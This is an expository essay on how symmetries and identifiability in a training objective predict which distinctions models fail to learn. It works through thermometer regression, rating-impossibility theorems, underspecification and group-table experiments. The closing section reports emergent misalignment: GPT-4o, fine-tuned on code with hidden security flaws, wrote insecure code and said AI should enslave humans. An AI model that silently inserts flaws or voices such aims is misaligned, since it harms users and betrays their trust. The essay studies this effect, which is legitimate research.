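# Predicting which distinctions a model will fail to learn from symmetries in its objective

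## What it means for an objective to leave a distinction open

Machine learning fits a mathematical function to examples. The designer picks a family of candidate functions that differ only in the values of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers step by step to improve a score. The *objective* is whatever supplies that score. It is usually a *loss*, a measure of error that training is meant to reduce, but it can also be a reward, a second model that grades the first, or a set of written rules. A *hypothesis* is any candidate that training could end on.

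Objectives often give several hypotheses exactly the same score, and then more data of the same kind will not separate them. Economists first discussed this problem in the 1910s and 1920s, according to *identification*, an entry in a dictionary of economics by Dufour and Hsiao (2008). Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability" in 1949, according to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020). He wanted to separate the errors that come from a limited sample from the limits that would remain with infinitely many observations.

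We can sometimes identify limits of the second kind before training, and might use them to predict from the objective alone what a trained model will get wrong. How reliable these predictions are depends on how closely what the objective leaves undetermined matches what the model actually fails to learn.

### Two coefficients and one sum

In the model y = a·x1 + b·x2, x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers that hang side by side on the same wall, so every training input has x1 = x2. Training has to find a and b. The target is 3·x1, so three examples with inputs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) have targets 3, 6 and 9. The loss is the average squared error.

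With x1 = x2, the model predicts (a + b)·x1, so its error on each example is (a + b − 3)·x1. Squaring and averaging over the three examples gives a loss of (14/3)·(a + b − 3)², which depends on the two coefficients only through their sum.

| (a, b) | Loss | Prediction at (4, 4) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| (−5, 8) | 0 | 12 | −5 |
| (1, 1) | 4.67 | 8 | 1 |
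| (2, 2) | 4.67 | 16 | 2 |

The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 0) both fit perfectly, and they agree on any new input where the readings match. Then somebody moves a thermometer, the input is (1, 0), and one pair predicts 1 while the other predicts 3. The designer meant 3·x1, so 3 is right. A million further examples with equal readings would change the factor 14/3 and nothing else. (Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, does stop at one particular pair, but which one depends on where it started.)

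### Symmetry, equivalence class, identifiability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines a symmetry in modern science as an invariance under a specified group of transformations. For example, the figure of a butterfly stays the same when reflected left to right. The entry also recounts Galileo's argument that no experiment inside a ship's closed cabin will reveal whether the ship is at rest or moving smoothly. Galileo could predict that failure from the symmetry between rest and smooth motion, without knowing the detailed laws behind each experiment. We can use the symmetries of an objective in the same way to predict which distinctions a model will fail to learn.

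For a loss, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, define a symmetry as a reversible transformation T of the parameters such that L(T(w)) = L(w) for every parameter setting w. In the thermometer example, adding any number c to a and subtracting it from b is such a transformation:

T_c: (a, b) → (a + c, b − c).

Each shift leaves the sum a + b unchanged, so the loss is unchanged too. Shifting by c and then by d is the same as shifting by c + d, and shifting by −c undoes a shift by c, so the shifts form a *group*. A group always divides the things it acts on into classes whose members it can turn into one another. Here the classes are the parallel lines a + b = constant.

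An *equivalence class* of an objective is a set of hypotheses that have the same score under it. A class can include hypotheses that a given symmetry does not connect. The last two rows of the table have the same loss because their sums, 2 and 4, are equally far from the target of 3, but no shift T_c turns one into the other. Shifts do connect all the perfect fits, since these all lie on the line a + b = 3.

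Symmetries of the objective are easy to confuse with symmetries of the data and of the learner. A symmetry of the data is a transformation of inputs that maps the training set onto itself, labels included. Swapping the two thermometers is one, because their readings are equal in every example. The learner is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained model. It has a symmetry if transforming the training data and the test input together leaves its output unchanged or, if training is random, leaves the distribution of outputs across runs unchanged. The shift T_c is neither kind, because it acts on hypotheses.

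A quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. It is "identifiable up to T" if the data would fix it except for transformations in the set T. Often a whole hypothesis is not identifiable but some of its features are. According to Dufour and Hsiao, in linear models with redundant inputs like these, a combination c1·a + c2·b is identifiable exactly when the vector (c1, c2) equals XᵀX·d for some vector d, where X is the table of training inputs. For the thermometers, every entry of XᵀX is 14, so the rule reduces to c1 = c2. The sum a + b is therefore identifiable, but neither the coefficient a alone nor the difference a − b is. An added assumption such as b = 0 would single out one pair, but that choice would come from the assumption rather than the data.

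A quantity can be unidentifiable to different degrees. Basse and Bojinov call the set of all values that fit the observations equally well the *identification region*. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, someone spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The number of oranges is open, but it cannot be six. For the prediction at (1, 0), the region is the entire number line, because any value of a can fit perfectly if b makes up the difference.

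### Where equal scores come from

Two parameter settings can score the same for different reasons. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026) distinguish three such reasons in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks as a Result of Explicit Symmetry Breaking*.

Some equal scores come from *reparametrisations*, changes to the parameters that leave the function unchanged. If a network multiplies its input by u·v, then doubling u and halving v changes no output. Neither does swapping two of the network's internal units along with their connections. No input can distinguish such settings, during training or afterwards, so the differences between them are harmless for anyone who only uses the outputs. They may matter if the model is trained further. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, which argues that good test scores leave much of the behaviour of language models unexplained,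 point out that two models with identical outputs and different parameters may respond differently to fine-tuning, a later round of training on a new task.

Other equal scores reflect distinctions that even a completely specified task does not require. A program that labels photographs as cats or dogs need not detect which way the animal is facing, since a mirrored photograph keeps its label. Ersoy and colleagues caution that preserving the labels does not mean that a given model will treat both versions alike, nor does it prove that some change of parameters leaves the loss unchanged. Proving the latter also requires that the transformation preserve the loss and the distribution of the data.

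A *contingent* freedom is one that a further constraint would remove. Ersoy and colleagues use a four-parameter model that computes p1·x1 + p2·x2, where p1 and p2 are each the product of two parameters. With no constraints, all four parameters can vary. Fixing the value of p1 leaves three dimensions of freedom, because p2 can still be anything. Fixing p2 as well leaves two. Those two are reparametrisations, the doubling and halving just described, and no constraint on the outputs can remove them. More generally, at an exact fit, each independent constraint removes one dimension of freedom, and this change is also visible in the curvature of the loss.

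The thermometer example is contingent in this sense. Adding a single training example with input (1, 0) and target 3 would make a = 3, b = 0 the only perfect fit. The contingent cases are the ones worth searching for, because someone may want the distinction and specific data would supply it. The boundaries are not sharp, though. If nobody will ever move a thermometer, the split between a and b looks more like a distinction the task does not require.

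### When an open distinction does harm

So the harm depends on what people intend to do with the model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) turns this into a formal test. The paper's hypotheses are reward functions, which assign a number to each step of an agent's behaviour, but the test works for any kind of hypothesis.

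Let f be the map from a hypothesis to everything that the training data could reveal about it. The *invariance partition* of f divides the hypotheses into groups, putting two in the same group exactly when f gives the same result for both. Let g be the map from a hypothesis to whatever the user wants to get out of it. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if, for all hypotheses h1 and h2,

f(h1) = f(h2) implies g(h1) = g(h2).

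With the thermometers, f(a, b) = a + b, and the partition is the family of parallel lines on which a + b is constant. If the user only wants predictions for equal readings, then g(a, b) = (a + b)·x1. This passes the test because any g that can be calculated from f's result alone passes. If the user wants the prediction at (1, 0), then g(a, b) = a, which fails because the hypotheses (1, 2) and (3, 0) have the same value of f but different values of g, and one such pair is enough to fail.

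The same ambiguity can be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. Different rewards can make the same behaviour optimal, so the behaviour alone may not reveal which reward a person is pursuing. This may not matter to an engineer who wants a machine to imitate the behaviour, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the person cares about. An ambiguity can therefore be called harmless only for specific uses, and those uses are hard to list for a model that other people will use in unforeseen ways.

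### From an open distinction to a predicted failure

The forecast from symmetry is an inference in three steps:

1. The objective is invariant under a transformation T.
2. So training, as far as the objective guides it, cannot choose between hypotheses that T turns into one another.
3. So the trained model will not learn the distinction between them.

Step 1 is a mathematical claim, which one can in principle check on paper before training. Step 2 follows from it, given the qualification about what guides training, but Step 3 is disputed.

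An *undetermined distinction* is a difference between hypotheses in the same equivalence class. An *unlearned distinction* is a difference that the trained model's outputs do not track. Step 3 infers that an undetermined distinction will be unlearned, but training always ends on some hypothesis, which gives a definite answer at (1, 0), and step 2 allows that answer to be 3. Factors other than the objective, called *tie-breakers*, determine which hypothesis in the class training selects. They can include the initial weights, the architecture, the input encoding, a preference for small parameters, or earlier training.

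Philosophers of science have had a similar argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan objected that radical claims about the limits of scientific evidence rely on confusing weak, nearly trivial forms of underdetermination with much stronger ones. Here the weak claim is that the objective does not guarantee the right answer at (1, 0), and the strong claim is that the model will get it wrong. The strong claim requires the extra premise that no tie-breaker favours the right hypothesis, and the symmetries of the objective do not show whether that is true.

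Identifiability doesn't guarantee successful learning either, because it concerns unlimited data and real training sets are finite. Dufour and Hsiao also mention pathological models that are identifiable but for which no estimation method converges on the truth.

Much evidence shows that open distinctions cause problems in practice. *Predicting is not Understanding*, a 2022 paper, notes that they are unavoidable when a model is applied to data unlike its training data, because the training objective doesn't measure error on such data.

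*Predicting is not Understanding* adds that the more such freedom there is, the more the outcome of training depends on arbitrary and chance factors. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that models with equally good scores on held-out data from the training domain behaved very differently outside it, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics. Skalse and colleagues conclude from theory that if a reward function learned in one environment is used in another where the agent can reach very different states, its values there will mostly reflect the learning algorithm's built-in biases. These results support the weak claim, because models that disagree cannot all be right, but some of them may be.

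An experiment by Reizinger and colleagues is direct evidence against the strong claim. They trained a small language model, a program that predicts the next symbol in a sequence, on strings of some number of "a"s followed by the same number of "b"s. These strings obey two rules: the counts match, and no "a" follows a "b". A prompt such as "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, so it has probability zero in the training data, and the loss is the same whatever the model writes after it. Whether the model still balances the counts is therefore an undetermined distinction. The model never balanced them before training, but did so in 43.7% of cases after training, averaged over 20 runs.

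Reizinger and colleagues then trained two more models, giving one a helpful extra signal about such prompts and the other a poisoned one. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but how well they balanced the counts varied widely. A forecaster who applied step 3 to the loss would have predicted that all three would fail.

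## When symmetry proves that a learner cannot tell two inputs apart

Predicting failure from the loss alone was wrong for the strings of "a"s and "b"s because some tie-breaker favoured balanced counts. But if every tie-breaker has the same symmetry as the loss, nothing in the procedure favours the right answer, and one can prove that the learner will miss the distinction.

In *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, Tupper and Shahriari (2016) proved a theorem of this kind for a puzzle from linguistics. In the puzzle, all words have two letters; CC, AA and HH are good words, and GA, EH and RA are bad ones. Given the new words YY and YZ, most people would presumably accept YY and reject YZ, since the good words are the ones whose letters match. Tupper and Shahriari did not know whether anyone had run exactly this test, but they cite similar ones in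 which people extended a rule about identical sounds to new sounds, which many learning algorithms cannot do.

### The theorem

Let D be the training data, a list of words with ratings (1 for good, 0 for bad), and let L(D, w) be the rating that a learner trained on D gives to the word w. Let τ be a transformation of words. Applying τ to every word in D, and leaving the ratings alone, gives a new data set τ(D). The theorem has two premises:

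- Symmetry of the data: τ(D) = D.
- Symmetry of the learner: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The proof takes one line:

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w).

The first equality follows from the symmetry of the data and the second from the symmetry of the learner, so the learner gives w and τ(w) the same rating. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, call this result "rating impossibility for invariant learners".

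For the word puzzle, suppose that no training word contains Y or Z. Let τ swap Y and Z when they are the second letter of a word, and leave everything else unchanged. Then τ changes nothing in the training data, but it turns YY into YZ. A learner with this symmetry must therefore give YY and YZ the same rating, so at least one of the two ratings is wrong. This is true even if the learner trains on all 576 two-letter words without Y or Z.

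The data's symmetry is easy to check here, but the learner's symmetry takes more work to check because it has to cover the architecture, the starting weights, the training algorithm and how the letters are fed to the network.

### Why ordinary training has the symmetry

A network needs numbers as input. In a *one-hot* encoding, each letter becomes a list of 26 numbers with a 1 in that letter's place and zeros elsewhere. A two-letter word is then a list of 52 numbers, and τ exchanges the last two.

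An ordinary feedforward network first multiplies its input w by a matrix of weights C, and its later steps depend on w only through the product Cw. If T is the matrix that carries out τ, then C(Tw) = (CT)w, so a network with weights C processes the transformed words exactly as a network with weights CT processes the original ones.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that gradient descent preserves this correspondence. Imagine two training runs, one on D from starting weights C₀ and one on τ(D) from starting weights C₀′, with C₀′T = C₀. Let G(C) be the gradient of the loss on D, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. By the chain rule, the gradient in the run on τ(D) is G(C′T)Tᵀ, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. After one step of size θ,

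C₁′T = C₀′T − θ·G(C₀′T)·TᵀT = C₀ − θ·G(C₀) = C₁.

This works if TᵀT is the identity matrix, which means T is a rotation or a reflection. The same calculation applies at every later step, so the two networks stay matched throughout training.

The starting weights are usually random rather than chosen to match, but it is enough that C₀ and C₀T have the same probability distribution. This holds for every rotation and reflection if each weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero.

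Many training procedures also penalise large weights. An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights, and an L1 penalty adds up their absolute values. Rotating the pair of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71). The squares still add up to 1, but the sum of the absolute values rises from 1 to 1.41. An L2 penalty is unchanged by any rotation or reflection, while an L1 penalty is unchanged only by reorderings of the inputs, with or without changes of sign. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove their result under the same restriction for Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight separately. Exchanging two one-hot inputs is a reordering, so it remains a symmetry in all these cases.

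The failure is also visible in the weights. The inputs for a second-position Y or Z are zero in every training word, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to the weights attached to them. Those weights keep their random starting values, or a penalty shrinks them regardless of the rule.

### What random starting weights change

When the starting weights are random, the theorem implies that the ratings of YY and YZ have the same distribution across training runs, and so the same average and spread. Within a single run the two ratings will usually differ, because the weights for Y and Z are different random draws.

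The symmetry also applies to the two ratings jointly, so a run that accepts YY and rejects YZ is exactly as probable as one that does the reverse. Some networks will therefore get both words right by luck, and someone who tested only one of these networks could easily conclude that it had learned the rule. The theorem is about the training procedure, so a fair test has to repeat the training many times.

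### The role of the encoding

Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random non-matching words. The networks had one, two or three hidden layers of 256 units, and each experiment ran 40 times with fresh data. There were three encodings:

- One-hot.
- *Haar*, which gives the letters 26 randomly oriented vectors of length 1, all at right angles to one another.
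- A distributed code of 26 bits per letter with three random bits set to 1, so that different letters often share bits.

With the one-hot and Haar encodings, the ratings of YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no discernible pattern, even though most of the networks had learned the training words almost perfectly. Extra layers made no difference. With the encoding with three active bits, the networks rated YY and ZZ higher on average than YZ and ZY, though the ratings were far from 1 and 0. The result for the first two encodings is slightly stronger than the theory guarantees, because the proof requires an activation function that is differentiable everywhere and the networks used one that is not.

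The theorem does not cover the three-bit code, because swapping the codes for Y and Z while leaving the other letters alone is generally no longer a rotation or a reflection. Y is now a new combination of bits, most of which also appear in the codes of other letters the network was trained on.

But overlap does not guarantee success. Tupper and Shahriari used arbitrary 26-bit codes in their earlier experiment, also with 40 repetitions, and their networks rated YZ and ZY as highly as YY and ZZ. The two experiments used different codes, activation functions and training algorithms, and neither shows which of these caused the different results.

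Brugiapaglia and colleagues also show how to construct inputs that a network with overlapping codes cannot tell apart. The 24 letters in the training words span at most 24 dimensions. If the codes have at least 26 dimensions, one can pick two vectors α and β of equal length that are at right angles to each other and to every trained letter. Swapping α and β in second position is then a reflection that leaves the training data unchanged, so the matching pair (α, α) and the non-matching pair (α, β) have the same distribution of ratings. However, α and β will probably not be the codes of any letters, so one might reasonably object that such inputs are not valid tests.

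In a further experiment, one network, the recogniser, turned each image of a handwritten digit into ten probabilities, one for each digit. A second network predicted whether two such lists came from the same digit. It trained on 2,400 pairs showing the digits 0 to 7, and 8s and 9s appeared only in the test. Lists from a good recogniser are nearly one-hot, and those from a poor one are noisier. The second network generalised better to 8s and 9s when the recogniser had trained for one pass through its data than after twelve, when the recogniser was at its best. This is a rather striking success for the theory, since one would normally expect better recognition to help.

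### Shared weights and richer data

Some architectures use the same weights for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested this on two older puzzles. In one, a network had to copy five-digit binary numbers. It trained only on even numbers, which end in 0, and was tested on odd numbers, which end in 1. A fully connected network copied 12% of the test numbers correctly, averaged over 100 random starts. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, copied 100% correctly.

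In the other puzzle, networks had to tell sequences such as "ga ti ga" from sequences such as "ga ti ti". The test used only new words, in a one-hot encoding. An unconstrained network scored 45% and a network that shared weights between words scored 100%, but the test had only four sequences.

The convolutional networks could compute fewer functions than the other networks, and they succeeded because the ones they could compute suited the task. Mitchell and Bowers chose which weights to share after working out the symmetries of each puzzle. The designers therefore supplied the missing information, which is a valid way to break the tie, but the network did not learn it from the data.

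For two-letter words, sharing weights changes which inputs a learner must rate alike under the theorem. Suppose the network multiplies both letters, u and v, by the same matrix C. No change to C can undo a swap of Y and Z in the second position only, because C also multiplies the first letter. A change to C can undo a swap in both positions, which turns YY into ZZ and YZ into ZY. But a learner can rate YY the same as ZZ, and YZ the same as ZY, and still follow the rule perfectly.

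This is a problem for two published extensions of the theorem. Brugiapaglia and colleagues extend it to recurrent networks, which read a word one letter at a time with the same weights. D'Inverno, Brugiapaglia and Ravanelli (2023), in *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning*, extend it to graph networks, which pass information between linked nodes. Both proofs fail for YY and YZ. One counterexample to the recurrent version is a learner that uses one-hot letters and rates a word by the squared distance between Cu and Cv. The distance is zero for YY in every run but positive for YZ, because the weights for Y and Z are separate random draws that training never changed. This learner meets the stated conditions and still tells the two words apart. A similar comparison of the two nodes gives a counterexample to the graph version. The proofs work if the first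 letter is familiar, but then they only show that the learner cannot tell apart words such as AY and AZ, which are both bad anyway.

The evidence against these architectures is therefore experimental. Brugiapaglia and colleagues found that LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, failed with one-hot and Haar encodings and generalised slightly with three active bits. D'Inverno and colleagues tested graph networks, representing each word as two linked nodes. One-hot and Haar encodings also failed there, a code with six active bits did best, and codes made of random normal numbers did slightly worse. So training may fail to find a comparison that would solve the problem, even when that comparison is available to the network.

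D'Inverno and colleagues also tried an identity problem without letter codes. Each graph was two rings joined by a link, and the task was to classify whether the rings were the same size. A network that compared the two joining nodes was trained on rings of three to eight nodes with one size left out, and it correctly classified every graph with the missing size. After training on sizes up to eight, it also correctly classified graphs with rings of nine nodes, but it misclassified many pairs of large rings when the test included sizes up to ten or eleven.

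Richer data can remove the other premise. If the training set includes AY with a bad rating and does not include AZ, then swapping Y and Z changes the data and the theorem no longer applies. The network may still fail, though. With one-hot inputs and separate weights for each position, it learns from AY only that a Y in second position goes with a bad rating, which gives it little reason to accept YY. Tupper and Shahriari conclude that algorithms with this symmetry need nearly all the letters in their training data before they can apply the rule everywhere.

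### When the data settle the answer but learning is too expensive

In the word puzzle, the training data don't determine the ratings of YY and YZ, but a learner's symmetry can cause failure even when the data fully determine the answer. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) builds on an observation that it credits to a 2004 paper by Ng. If a symmetric learner can learn a function f, it can learn every transformed version of f just as well, because transforming the data only transforms its answer. If those versions are numerous and have little in common, gradient descent gets almost no signal about which version is the target.

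Abbe and Boix-Adserà measure this with a quantity they call *alignment*:

alignment = max over h of the average over g of (E[f(g(x))·h(x)])².

Here g ranges over the symmetries of the learner, h ranges over functions with an average square of 1, and E is the average over inputs x. A high value means that one function h correlates with many versions of f, and so could help training get started.

For example, let each input be a string of d numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f be the product of k of them. A fully connected network with independent, symmetric random starting weights treats every input position the same way, so every reordering of the positions is a symmetry. Reordering the positions can turn f into any product of k positions. These products are uncorrelated, so the alignment is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose k positions out of d.

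| Positions multiplied (k), out of d = 20 | Versions of f | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 190 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.000005 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |

Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that gradient descent with slightly noisy gradients cannot learn f efficiently if the alignment is very small and the inputs have the same symmetry as the learner. They also show that a fully connected network of any depth, trained on such strings, can beat a constant guess of zero only if f has a noticeable component made of products of very few positions or of nearly all of them.

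A second result covers ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example at a time. The target is the sum of the inputs modulo 8, with noise added to the labels. If a learner with normally distributed starting weights could learn this sum, it could also learn it after someone secretly flipped the signs of some inputs, which would break a standard cryptographic assumption. The limit applies only to networks with starting weights like these. A network could be set up to compute the sum before training, and earlier work found that carefully designed networks can imitate any efficient learning algorithm.

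These results concern the symmetry of the training procedure, which Abbe and Boix-Adserà distinguish from the symmetry of the architecture. For example, rotating the input to a fully connected network generally changes its output, even though its training procedure is symmetric under rotation. Building the right symmetry into the architecture made learning easy for Mitchell and Bowers, but it may not always do so.

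*On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (Kiani, Le and colleagues, 2024) proves that knowing a function's symmetry often does not make it much easier to learn. The paper measures difficulty by how many approximate averages over the data a learner has to request, a measure that covers gradient descent. Learning an arbitrary yes-or-no function of n bits that stays the same when the bits shift around in a circle still takes on the order of 2ⁿ/n requests, so knowing the symmetry saves only a factor of n. If the function stays the same under every reordering of the bits, it depends only on how many are 1, and the number of requests falls to about √n. Both figures are for the hardest functions in each class, and a particular function may be much easier to learn.

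### A new token in a language model

The theorem does not apply to the letters Y and Z in a model already trained on a large body of text. If we count only the word puzzle as data, the starting weights already treat Y and Z differently because of the earlier training. If we also count the earlier text, swapping Y and Z changes the data, because the two letters appear in different contexts. Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and look up a vector for each token in a table. Inventing a word doesn't usually restore the symmetry, because the model splits it into familiar tokens.

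Suppose instead that an engineer adds two new tokens, again called Y and Z, gives each an independent random vector, and never trains on either. Swapping them everywhere leaves the data and the learner unchanged. But the model uses the same embedding table at every position, so the swap pairs YY with ZZ and YZ with ZY, as it did for other networks with shared weights. The model may therefore still be able to tell YY from YZ.

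*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that fully connected networks trained by stochastic gradient descent or Adam cannot generalise to unseen symbols on a family of template-matching tasks, however long they train, even though some weights would solve the tasks. It proves a positive result for transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

The symmetry does prevent the model from learning anything specific to one of the new tokens. If the engineer intends Y as the name of a drug and Z as the name of a city, training on other text cannot teach the model which is which. Defining the tokens in the prompt solves this without breaking the symmetry, because swapping the tokens also swaps their definitions. If the engineer gives both tokens the same starting vector, such as the average of all the existing ones, then YY and YZ are identical inputs to the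 network, and it will treat them identically in every run.

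## What decides when the objective does not

The impossibility theorem for the word puzzle needs a learner that shares the symmetry of its data. Most training runs include some tie-breaker that spoils the symmetry, and a distinction that the objective leaves open can then end in four ways. The trained model may:

- treat both sides alike (an *indifferent* outcome);
- pick a side at random, so that runs differ (*random*);
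- pick the same side in every run (*consistent*);
- represent the distinction in its internal activations but not act on it (*dormant*).

The theorem rules out only consistent outcomes. If the objective leaves a distinction undetermined, it follows that the model will not learn it only if we assume the outcome is indifferent or dormant. That inference fails whenever chance or a steady bias leads the model to the correct answer.

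### Splitting a sum between two coefficients

In the thermometer model y = a·x1 + b·x2, the right predictions are 3 at (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 1), and the training data settle neither. The loss, (14/3)·(a + b − 3)², has the same derivative with respect to both coefficients:

∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂b = (28/3)·(a + b − 3).

Every step of gradient descent therefore adds the same amount to a and to b. The sum moves to 3, and the difference a − b never changes. Descent from (0, 0) keeps the difference at 0 and ends at (1.5, 1.5), while descent from (1, 0) keeps it at 1 and ends at (2, 1).

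| Tie-breaker | (a, b) | Prediction at (1, 0) | Prediction at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest L2 penalty among perfect fits | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Smallest L1 penalty among perfect fits | any split with a, b ≥ 0 | 0 to 3 | 3 to 0 |
| Second reading in a unit ten times larger, from (0, 0) | (2.97, 0.03) | 2.97 | 0.03 |
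| Earlier training on (1, 0) with target 3, from (0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |

The L2 penalty is a² + b², which is 4.5 for the even split, 5 for (2, 1) and 9 for (3, 0). The L1 penalty is |a| + |b|, which is 3 for every non-negative split, so these splits are all tied. It does rule out (−5, 8), whose penalty is 13.

In the last two rows, the model gets the answer nearly or exactly right, for reasons unrelated to the objective. In the first of these rows, the second thermometer's readings are in a unit ten times larger, so its numbers are a tenth as big. Gradient descent then changes b a tenth as fast, and b counts for a tenth as much in the prediction, so a ends up with 99% of the sum. (The table gives both coefficients in the original units.) In the last row, earlier training has already produced a model that fits the new data, so gradient descent changes neither coefficient.

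The spread of the random starting values determines how much the final values vary between runs. If a and b start as independent draws with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the final a has mean 1.5 and standard deviation s/√2. With s = 0.01, a and b end up nearly equal in every run, and with s = 3, their final values vary widely between runs.

A dormant outcome is possible only in a model with internal units. Suppose one unit computes x1 − x2 and its outgoing weight starts at zero. The unit's activation is zero on every training example, so gradient descent never changes that weight. At (1, 0) the activation is 1, which anyone inspecting the network could see, but it has no effect on the output.

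*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves a much more general version of the L2 result. If reflecting the parameters in some mirror leaves the loss unchanged, sufficiently strong weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights, much like an L2 penalty) or gradient noise pushes the solution onto the mirror. For the thermometers, the reflection swaps a and b, and the mirror is the line a = b. In that case any L2 penalty is enough, however weak.

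### Retraining as a test

The two-thermometer problem also occurs in epidemic forecasting. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Case counts from that period determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit them equally well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which studied such ties as *underspecification*, found that two such pairs could predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure's starting value of D determined which forecast it produced.

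The paper tested for underspecification by retraining the same model with different random seeds. Fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points.

Retraining a model with different seeds detects only outcomes that vary between runs. The paper contrasts underspecification with cases where a model must rely on a misleading feature to get the best score, so one would expect every retrained copy to share the defect. But copies can also share a defect that the objective never favoured, if the same tie-breaker affects all of them. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data determined the outcome.

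Architecture can be a tie-breaker of this kind. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes networks trained to classify strings of parentheses using data that fit two rules: the numbers of opening and closing parentheses match, or the parentheses nest properly. The string ")(" satisfies only the first. Many networks that were perfectly accurate on data like the training set clustered around one rule or the other on unseen strings. In a similar task, *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* found that LSTMs consistently learned the nesting rule, while the results for transformers varied with the seed and the training settings. Retraining only LSTMs would therefore not have revealed that the data were ambiguous.

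### Networks trained on the overlap of two groups

A group's multiplication table gives the result of combining any two of its elements. S4 is the group of all 24 ways to reorder four objects, and combining two of them means doing one after the other. A4×Z/2Z also has 24 elements, each pairing one of the 12 even reorderings (those that take an even number of swaps) with a bit. The elements of the two groups can be matched so that the tables agree on more than half of their entries.

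In one set of experiments, researchers trained small networks only on the entries where two such tables agree. A network could fit those entries perfectly and then complete the rest of the table according to either group or neither.

They trained 10,000 networks on the overlap of S4 and A4×Z/2Z. About 6.5% learned S4, 0.5% learned A4×Z/2Z, and the other 93% learned neither. With the larger groups S5 and A5×Z/2Z, which agree on 55% of their entries, about 4 networks in 100 learned the first and 6 the second, too few to show a preference. In a third pair, one group was commutative (the order of the two factors makes no difference) and the other was not. The networks learned only the commutative group.

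So the same training procedure gave a roughly random outcome for one pair of groups, a strong bias for another and a consistent outcome for a third. The 93% is also a reason for forecasters not to treat "S4 or A4×Z/2Z?" as a choice between two answers, since a great many other functions fit the overlap and most networks learned one of those.

The researchers tested whether networks prefer the simpler group, using three measures of simplicity on the 10,000 networks: the final training loss, the overall size of the weights, and the *local learning coefficient*. The last estimates how freely the weights can change near a solution without raising the loss, and is lower for simpler solutions. Networks that learned S4 tended to score lower on all three, so each measure was somewhat predictive. But many networks with a low coefficient and a low training loss had learned neither group. The coefficient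 also tracked the training loss so closely that the experiment could not separate the two. All three are measured after training, too late to forecast the outcome. The researchers looked for a measure of the groups themselves that would predict which group a network would learn, but found none.

Training involved no randomness after the starting weights were set, so those weights strictly determined the result. To find out when a result became stable, the researchers slightly changed the weights at various points and then let training continue. The choice of group became stable some time after the start, but well before it showed in the network's answers on unseen entries.

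They also tried earlier training as a tie-breaker. They took networks that had already learned all of S5 and trained them further on only its overlap with A5×Z/2Z. The networks already fitted the overlap, but 7% of them lost part of S5 while keeping perfect accuracy on the overlap, unlike the thermometer model that starts at (3, 0), which does not change. Evidently, a network can lose a right answer during further training if the objective does not distinguish it from wrong ones.

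### A narrow reading and a broad one

Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples from one topic also leaves open how it will behave on every other topic. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without any warning about it. These data fit both a narrow reading, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "be an assistant that harms people", because they include no other kind of request.

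The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and almost zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect *emergent misalignment*.

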